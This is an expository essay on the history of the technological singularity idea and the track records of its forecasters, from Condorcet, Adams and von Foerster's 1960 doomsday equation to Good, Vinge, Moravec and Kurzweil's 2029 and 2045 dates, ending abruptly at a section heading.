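# The singularity idea and the reputations of its forecasters, from von Neumann to Kurzweil and Hofstadter

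## What is the singularity, and why do Kurzweil and Hofstadter matter to it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, transforms human affairs in ways that people living before it cannot foresee or control. The idea goes back at least to remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. It is well known today largely because of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts it will happen in 2045. Researchers disagree about whether anything of the kind will happen, partly because different writers use the word to mean different things.

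Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who writes "AI" for a system at human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. But human intelligence varies from person to person, as Walsh notes, and authors who write about machines passing it seldom say whether they mean the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived.

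### Three ideas under one name

The most useful classification of the term's meanings comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a short essay, Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He named the first school accelerating change, and its best-known advocate is Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, when in fact technology feeds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

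The event horizon thesis comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for about a hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. The strong form of the thesis holds that nobody can predict anything past that point. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move next. By the same reasoning, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

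The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement. Later writers speak of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds or improves its own successor, which then does the same. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement leads to, on average. In the strong version the number is above one, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and improvement stops only near the limits of physics. If the number is below one, the gains dwindle. Walsh describes a machine whose every gain is half the size of the last. If the first redesign adds 50 per cent of the machine's original ability, the next 25 and the next 12.5, it can go on improving itself for ever without getting past double its starting level.

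Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Anyone who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon rules out predictions about a world run by minds we cannot outguess. The intelligence explosion implies that once machines do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, so a curve fitted to the work of human engineers will be far too slow. Yudkowsky later told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that "Smarter-than-human AI breaks your graphs." The event horizon and the intelligence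 explosion also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because saying that a machine will race up to the limits of physics is already a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) argued that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without looking into one, and in his view people can likewise make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. This resolves the first contradiction for anyone who drops the strong form of Vinge's claim, but the second remains. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045, yet on Good's account the old curve should stop being a guide during those sixteen years.

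Some writers think the word "singularity" still has a shared meaning. After several years of conferences and essays, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But he still had to divide them into two kinds. In some, artificial minds overtake people, while in others, including Kurzweil's, people amplify their own minds by merging with machines. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings but found that they mostly fall into Yudkowsky's three groups.

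Yudkowsky's division is the one to use for judging forecasters, because the three ideas differ in what they allow anyone to forecast. Forecasters can derive dates from accelerating change. Under the event horizon idea, they can't predict details beyond a certain point. The intelligence explosion idea describes a mechanism but gives no date. Yudkowsky told Horgan that no graph shows progress towards the self-improvement threshold, so nobody can know whether it is near or far. He also said that he had stopped using the word "Singularity", which had too many incompatible meanings. Walsh, for example, calls a singularity improbable, meaning a runaway, exponential growth in machine intelligence. But in the same article he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so a reader who takes "singularity" to mean superintelligence would count him as a believer.

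### Three growth curves

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity no longer has a finite value. Writers on the technological singularity describe three kinds of growth, and only one of them has such a point.

Exponential growth follows x = a·e^(kt), where a is the starting value, k the growth rate and t the time. The quantity grows in proportion to its own size, so it always takes the same time to double. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account growing at 1 per cent a year, which doubles in about 70 years and doubles again after another 70.

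Hyperbolic growth follows x = c/(T − t). The growth rate rises as the quantity x gets bigger, and at the date T the formula divides by zero.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows x = K/(1 + b·e^(−kt)), where K is a ceiling and b sets the starting value. It is almost exponential at first and flattens as it nears K.

The table starts all three at 1, with a growth rate of about 10 per cent a year at the outset. (The constants are a = 1 and k = 0.1 for the exponential; c = 10 and T = 10 for the hyperbola; K = 10, b = 9 and k = 0.1 for the logistic curve.)

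| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.15 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | 2.32 |
| 20 | 7.39 | – | 4.51 |
| 50 | 148 | – | 9.43 |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years forever, so it has a finite value on every date. The hyperbola takes 5 years for its first doubling, 2.5 for the second, 1.25 for the third, and so on. Those intervals add up to 10 years, so it doubles an unlimited number of times before year 10. Felten's test for a literal singularity is whether the doubling time shrinks to zero.

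In the row for year 2, the three curves are so close that a little noise in the data would make them indistinguishable, although one grows toward infinity and another levels off at 10. A forecaster who extends an early trend is choosing one of these formulas without enough data to know which is right.

The strength of the feedback determines whether growth is exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose knowledge X grows at a rate g·X^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Sandberg reports the known result that growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, and that knowledge goes to infinity at a finite date if φ is greater than 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through a similar case in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He let knowledge W grow at the rate V + 1, where V is the world's computing power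 and the 1 stands for unaided human effort. If computing power rises in step with knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise with knowledge, then V = W² and the solution is W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. A small change in the feedback can change the outcome. In an example from Sandberg, adding a logarithmic bonus to proportional growth makes it much faster than exponential but still finite on every date, while squaring the logarithm in the same equation produces a true singularity.

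Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or society outgrows an exponential over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that human population had once grown at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, whereas an exponential grows at a constant rate. Christiano is right about the past, since growth has sped up, possibly in jumps. Several researchers have fitted a hyperbola to world population, and according to Sandberg the fit looked good until about 1970, when the real numbers fell away from the curve. That was long before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. The economist Robin Hanson got a better fit to the long history of world output with a handful of exponentials, each taking over from the last. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years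 in the industrial era.

This weakens the singularity idea less than it may seem to. Sandberg points out that the equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as a sign that the theory has reached its limit, not as a reason to discard it. Kurzweil's definition doesn't require infinite growth either. In "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, with growth rates that are "still finite but so extreme" that history seems to rupture. He also wrote there that the trend turns explosive at a "knee of the curve". A year later he granted to Kelly that an exponential has no knee, because it looks the same everywhere, but he argued that its consequences still change. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected machines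 to 80,000, a few thousand scientists took an interest, whereas its growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

Unlike transistors, which can be counted, intelligence has no agreed unit, so "intelligence will grow exponentially" is not yet a definite claim. Walsh observes that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the shape of the curve depends on the scale chosen.

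### Kurzweil and Hofstadter

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, first became known for his inventions. At 17 he built a computer that composed music, and he later built a reading machine for blind people and a synthesizer that imitated a grand piano. In 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* introduced him as a prominent inventor, mathematician and entrepreneur. He works for Google, and his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both of his famous dates, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports. He matters here because for decades he has published forecasts with years attached, which gives other people a long list of claims to check.

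Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist rather than a professional futurist. His Pulitzer Prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) draws on mathematical logic, Escher's pictures and Bach's fugues to explore how a self could arise from parts that have no self. He matters to this history because he had spent his career studying thought, read the singularity writers closely and found much of what they wrote hard to accept. He also had his own expectations about what computers would and would not be able to do. Events have since tested those expectations, and he has publicly changed his mind.

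### What it takes to score a forecast

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 cannot be judged right or wrong for another two decades. Until then, much of the evidence about whether to trust him comes from his forecasts whose dates have already passed, and how one counts them matters a good deal.

A forecast can be checked only if it has a date and a claim clear enough that people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it came true. Kurzweil's best-known milestone has a date, but the claim is less clear. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records that his 2005 book has a machine passing a Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a profile from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, also presents him as forecasting a computer that can do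 any job a human can, better and faster. A machine might pass the test years before it could do every job, and even passing the test depends on who judges and for how long. The 2045 forecast is even less clear. Mediafax quotes him as saying that intelligence will have increased a millionfold by then, but there is no scale on which to check this.

A forecaster's track record, the share of past predictions that came true, also depends on how partial successes are scored. Suppose that of ten predictions, six came true, two came half true and two failed. The forecaster scores 60 per cent if only the fully correct predictions count, 70 if the half-true ones get half marks, and 80 if they get full marks. Lateness raises the same problem, since a strict marker would count a device that arrives three years late as a miss, while a lenient one might accept it as close enough. RIA Novosti repeats Kurzweil's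 own figure of 86 per cent, which readers cannot assess without knowing who scored the predictions and how.

The share of predictions that came true also doesn't reflect how hard they were or how confident the forecaster was in each. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches results. If someone gives each of twenty events a 70 per cent chance, about fourteen should happen. If only eight do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all twenty do, the forecaster was underconfident. Calibration can be measured only when the forecaster states probabilities, so someone who just announces a year can have a track record but not a calibration score.

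Detail can also mislead. Yudkowsky reminded Horgan that added detail often makes a story sound more convincing, even though two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. If superintelligence by some date has a 70 per cent chance, and a merger of humans with machines has an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of both is 49 per cent.

Every prediction scored so far concerns a world in which people did most of the inventing. If Yudkowsky is right that past trends will stop holding once AI is smarter than humans, then even a very good score is decent evidence about when such AI will arrive but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards.

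## Where did the idea come from?

Long before anyone built a computer, people argued that progress speeds itself up. The earliest versions of the argument concerned human minds, human energy and population. A 1932 magazine story introduced the idea of machines that design better machines, which became a serious argument in 1965. By 1993, most of what later writers would say about the singularity was in print.

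### Progress that feeds on itself

The oldest candidate is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in a revolutionary prison in 1794. Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that Condorcet was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model one mathematically. In the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote in hiding, Condorcet reasoned that discoveries lead to better instruments and teaching, that better-taught people make more discoveries, and that medicine and education might eventually improve people's inborn abilities too. Knowledge would thus improve the minds that produce it, much as Good later argued that machines would design better machines.

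But Condorcet gave no date, and the best-known mathematical passage in the *Sketch* describes something slower than an explosion. He was writing about the length of human life, and he distinguished a quantity that keeps rising towards a limit from one that eventually passes any given number. Neither reaches infinity at a finite date. Prasad's claim is fair about the feedback but generous in crediting Condorcet with the idea of an explosion.

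The American historian Henry Adams worked out a date. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that most accounts of the singularity movement overlook him, although he had much of the idea by 1909. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter he wrote in 1904, he measured progress by the power people controlled. He used the world's coal output as his measure and estimated that it had doubled every ten years since 1840. Five years later, in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", he extended the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity".

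He used an odd rule, supposing that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then a last one of about 4, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 years and about 4½, putting the end around 2025.

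No historical evidence supports taking that square root, and the result depends on the unit of time. The 300-year mechanical phase is 3,600 months long, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so working in months makes the electrical phase last 5 years instead of 17. Both of Adams's end dates have passed. His coal trend also failed. Doubling every decade would have multiplied coal output about a thousandfold over the twentieth century, but it rose less than tenfold.

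In Condorcet's and Adams's accounts, people still did the thinking. John W. Campbell gave that role to machines in his 1932 science-fiction story "The Last Evolution". When invaders attack the solar system, human-built thinking machines design better machines to resist them, ending with a being of pure energy that defeats the invaders too late to save humanity. Campbell described machines designing their successors more than thirty years before Good did, but he did so in fiction and made no forecast that could be checked.

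The word "singularity" came from John von Neumann, or at least from a friend's memory of him. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published an obituary that recalled a conversation between them about how the ever-faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam recorded no mechanism or date, and the remark doesn't mention intelligent machines.

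Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which has a technical meaning that both men knew well. The hyperbola c/(T − t) goes to infinity at T, whereas near an essential singularity a function has no limit, finite or infinite, and swings between wildly different values. Taken literally, the phrase fits unpredictability better than infinite growth. But one adjective in a paraphrase of a private conversation is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant. The closest he came to the idea in his own writing was a 1955 magazine essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", in which he worried that technology was outgrowing a planet of fixed size.

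### A doomsday that came and went

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their subject was world population, not intelligent machines. But they fitted a curve with a true mathematical singularity to real data and named a date that has now passed, so readers can follow the forecast from assumption to failure.

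Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply, compete for food and level off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students suggested that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can organise itself better, keep more of its members alive and so grow faster still. They wrote this as a growth rate that rises with the population N:

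growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. Multiply the rate by N to get the number of people added each year, and it is proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). This is the feedback equation that Sandberg discussed, with φ = 1 + 1/k. Since φ is greater than 1 for every positive k, the assumption already guaranteed a singularity, and the data only had to settle when. The solution is

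N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, t₀ is doomsday and K is a constant that collects the others.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay about 7 per cent away from the curve, which is impressive for two thousand years of patchy records.

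At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The real population was about 3 billion. At the start of 2025, only 1.87 years remained. Raised to the same power, that is 1.86, so the formula gives 96 billion people, compared with a real population of about 8.2 billion.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth per year in the formula |
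|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 99.87 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 52.87 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 39.87 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 2022 | 4.87 | 37 | 8 | 20% |
| 2025 | 1.87 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

(The formula's values are for 1 January. The dates at which the population reached 2, 4, 5 and 8 billion come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).)

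On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time left before doomsday. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which quotes *Science*, demographers objected that the population could hardly double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. They were right, but the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until May 2025, so their objection doesn't help much in predicting when the curve would fail.

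### When and why the fit broke

Accounts conflict on when the equation failed. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the real population was still above the projection in 1994. Sandberg dated the failure to about 1970.

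As the table shows, the real population in 1960 was a little above the curve and growing faster than it. Real growth peaked in the early 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and then began to fall, while the formula's growth rate kept rising and overtook it in the mid-1970s. The real population was still larger at that point, so the formula's total didn't catch up until about 1993, after which it exceeded the real population by a widening gap. For nearly two of the three decades in which the equation gave good totals, its growth rate was badly wrong, so anyone who watched only the totals would have noticed the problem very late.

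The cause was a mistake about where the growth came from. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that better nutrition, sanitation and medicine had kept more children alive, and that people had not been having many more of them. Human cooperation helped bring about these improvements, so von Foerster's feedback was partly real, but it worked by lowering the death rate, which can't go below zero. At 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, roughly the world's rate in 1960, the population could grow by no more than 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody died. The formula's growth rate passes that limit in 1998. To keep up with the curve after that, people would have needed to have more babies. Instead, families became smaller as more children survived and as women gained schooling, paid work and contraception.

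Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told the same magazine that nobody in 1960 knew growth was about to peak. Spears thinks specialists already understood that such acceleration couldn't last. Both can be right, since it is easier to see that a trend must end than to say when. The public health expert Harold Dorn misjudged the timing. Two years after the paper, he wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted on Slashdot, but its totals stayed fairly accurate for thirty years.

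The forecast is still far too high if doomsday is moved to the latest date within its error margin, the spring of 2032. With the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 25 billion people for the start of 2025, three times the real number. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, according to Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026).

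Von Foerster may not have believed in his doomsday. The calculated date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but 13 November was also his birthday, and Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of day was a joke. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. His papers show that in an early draft humanity would "choke" to death, which he later changed to our great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death". But he also defended the mathematics in print against angry letters. *Time* reported the paper more or less at face value in 1960, and according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography kept citing it into the 1980s, usually without irony.

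The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the equation in *Science* in October 2026 and took its failure as a warning against extrapolating from exceptional periods of history. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek. He argued that von Foerster expected society to find a way to regulate itself, and that the singularity showed what would happen if it didn't. The 1960 paper gives this reading some support. Von Foerster and his co-authors said that the curve held only if growth continued as before, and they proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Most of that fall came from people's own choices, although some governments used coercion, as China did with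 its one-child policy.

*Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" that researchers held in Vienna to mark the day von Foerster had predicted for doomsday. The agenda included superintelligent computers, antibiotic resistance and nuclear weapons, and the participants debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Von Foerster's warning can't settle that question, because birth rates fell for reasons that had little to do with his equation in *Science*.

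### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking before he wrote "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965. The core of the paper is an argument that takes up a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
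3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to improve on their best designs, including itself. But Good compared the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a computer. A machine could be a better engineer than anybody alive and still fall short of the thousands of engineers, factories and suppliers that produced it. This is a gap in step 3, though perhaps a temporary one, since the machine's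 owners could presumably make copies of it.

Step 4 is weaker. Even if a machine can design a better successor, the improvement may be small or the work may take a long time. Good assumed without argument that the gains wouldn't shrink the way they do for Walsh's imaginary machine.

He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That miss alone doesn't show that he was a bad forecaster, because "more probable than not" could mean as little as 51 per cent, and forecasts made at 51 per cent should fail almost half the time. Nor does the miss weaken the four steps, since none of them includes a date.

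Good's opinion of the outcome later changed. He opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

### Putting a clock on it

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, tried to work out how long an intelligence explosion would take. In "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985), he considered a research community of machines as capable as human scientists, working to make computers faster. If they need four years to double their speed, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, and so on. The intervals add up to eight years, after which the speed is infinite. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point".

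It is the shrinking doubling time of a hyperbola again, now with a cause. Solomonoff also avoided the weak spot in Good's third step, because he compared the machines with a whole research community. But his eight years depend on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the intervals are 4, 3, 2.25 years and so on, which add up to 16 years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes four years and growth is exponential, with no infinity point. If the work more than doubles each time, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

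So the answer depends entirely on how quickly research gets harder, which Solomonoff's example leaves out. The example also gives no date, because its eight years begin only when machines match human researchers.

Hans Moravec, who had been writing about self-improving machines since 1977, tried to date that beginning by working out when computers would match the brain's computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which was understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs. He scaled that up to the size of the brain and got about ten trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer would have that much power before 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

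By his own estimate, Moravec was right about the supercomputers, with years to spare. Japan's Earth Simulator, built to model the climate, ran at more than 35 trillion operations a second in 2002, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Moravec had forecast computing power, which had a long record of regular growth, and had expected human-level intelligence to arrive with the hardware.

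In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to about a hundred trillion operations a second. He now expected human-level AI by 2040 instead of 2010, a forecast that is still open, and machines far beyond that level by 2050. The new hardware estimate explains little of the thirty-year delay. A factor of ten is a bit more than three doublings, or about five years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. The rest of the delay has to come from requirements other than hardware, and Moravec had no trend for those as good as the one for chips.

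### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its modern meaning in a short 1983 article in *Omni* magazine. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Fisher and Severini note that Vinge was, oddly, more certain that the event would come than of how it would happen. He thought the technical route could not yet be predicted and did not matter.

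Vinge described the route in much more detail ten years later in "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay for a NASA symposium. Superhuman intelligence might arise in a single computer, or in a large network together with its users. It could also come from links between people and computers so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or from biological improvements to the human brain. Three of these routes depend on better computer hardware, and he relied on its steady progress for his timing. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

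Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the 1993 essay: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and the human desire for competitive advantage. The last was new to Vinge's argument. He argued that every advance in automation gives an advantage in business or war, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This was his answer to anyone who thought people would see the danger and stop, as von Foerster had hoped they would with population. It also removes a weakness in the argument of Good, who explains what an ultraintelligent machine would do but gives no strong reason to expect that anyone will build one.

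Fisher and Severini call Vinge a "strong" believer who thought the transformation inevitable. They contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 called it likely, provided that present trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible. The description of Vinge fits his 1983 article, but by 1993 he was closer to Bostrom than they allow. He argued that the singularity will happen if it can, and he also discussed what the world would look like if it can't. In that case, people would fail to automate the design of increasingly complicated hardware, and he expected the performance curves to start levelling off in the early 2000s. Few of the other writers in this history named evidence that would count against their forecasts.

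Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the early date, since none existed in 2005. "Surprised" isn't a probability, so it would be hard to say how badly he had done if it arrived in 2031, but a 25-year window ending 37 years after the forecast is modest by the standards of the subject.

### What they passed on, and where they part

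Vinge's 1993 essay connects most of these writers. He quoted Good's argument at length and also Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, commenting that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. He disagreed with Good about control, because he thought the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Moravec then wrote his equations for Vinge's singularity, and Kurzweil based his books on the same hardware curves. The older writers had less influence. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" sounds much like Adams's "law of acceleration", but Adams has received little credit for it.

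These writers differ most over who does the inventing. In Condorcet, Adams and von Foerster, people do it, and growth depends on their number, their knowledge or the energy they control. People take about twenty years to grow up. They can also decide to have fewer children, and population stopped following von Foerster's curve because they did. In Campbell, Good and Solomonoff, machines take over the inventing. Vinge allowed for both, since two of his four routes involve improved human beings.

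This limits what we can learn about intelligent machines from the failed 2026 forecast. Factories can make computers without waiting for a generation to grow up, so the limit that stopped population growth needn't apply to them. But von Foerster's loop looked sound for two thousand years, and his equation didn't include the limit that would stop it, which was that the death rate couldn't fall below zero. A loop of machines designing machines could have a similar hidden limit. It would most likely come from the work each improvement takes, which Good passed over and Solomonoff held constant.

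None of the dates came from the loop itself. Adams got his from a square root, von Foerster from a fitted curve, and Moravec and Vinge from the progress of computer hardware. Good gave no calculation adequate to support his forecast for the twentieth century.

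## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045, and does the argument hold?

Kurzweil took his dates from computer hardware, as Moravec and Vinge had done. He added a theory of why hardware keeps improving and an account of where the software would come from. He makes much the same argument in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in two later ones, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*:

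1. Any single technology follows an S-curve, so its improvement eventually levels off.
2. When one technology levels off, another takes over, so the capability they share keeps growing exponentially.
3. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown this way for about a century.
4. An estimate of how much computing the brain does therefore gives a date when cheap machines will match it.
5. Brain research and machine learning will supply the software, so human-level AI will arrive by 2029.
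6. Computing power will go on growing and people will merge with their machines, which brings the singularity by 2045.

### Why one S-curve follows another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained why he expects new technologies to keep replacing old ones. Evolution, which he defines very broadly, uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, so better machines speed up the design of their successors. Success also attracts money. A method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip eventually reaches its limit, but by then a large industry wants more computing and has better tools for finding another way to get it.

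His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations a second $1,000 could buy. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Computing per dollar grew through all five, and the growth sped up, with a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

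He put the feedback into a simple model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount the world spends on computing. With c₁ and c₂ as constants,

V = c₁·W

growth of W per year = c₂·N·V

If spending stays level, W grows in proportion to its own size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It outruns any ordinary exponential, though it is still finite on every date. (The solution he printed is wrong, because its exponent works out as t², which grows far more slowly than a double exponential. But his equations do lead to a double exponential, so the slip does no harm.)

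The curve he fitted to the data is

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys. It gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, and drops below a year from 2015.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron, and then by an assumed 200 calculations a second per connection. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power late in 2023, although elsewhere in the same essay he wrote "around 2020".

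By 2005 Kurzweil was using 10¹⁶. He told Kelly that he had compared four ways of estimating the computation needed to reproduce the brain's functions. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and he chose the highest to be safe. The lowest is the figure Moravec got from the retina. It is also roughly what the multiplication gives if neurons fire about once a second on average, which is closer than 200 to what neuroscientists measure.

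So the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but that is only 6.6 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, an error that large moves the hardware date by about nine years, or about six on Kurzweil's faster curve. Critics who attack the brain estimate are mostly wasting their effort unless they think it is wrong by a factor of a million or more.

Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022, cost about $1,600, or close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 660 trillion with the short, imprecise numbers that AI programs often use. Kurzweil's curve gives roughly 9,000 trillion for that year. The card therefore matches the low estimate of the brain's speed but falls well short of the high one.

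Even a perfect match would not have made the card intelligent, and Kurzweil has never claimed it would. In 2001 he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Moravec's experience with supercomputers shows why that distinction matters. Most of the uncertainty about 2029 lies in the step from hardware to intelligence.

### Where 2029 comes from

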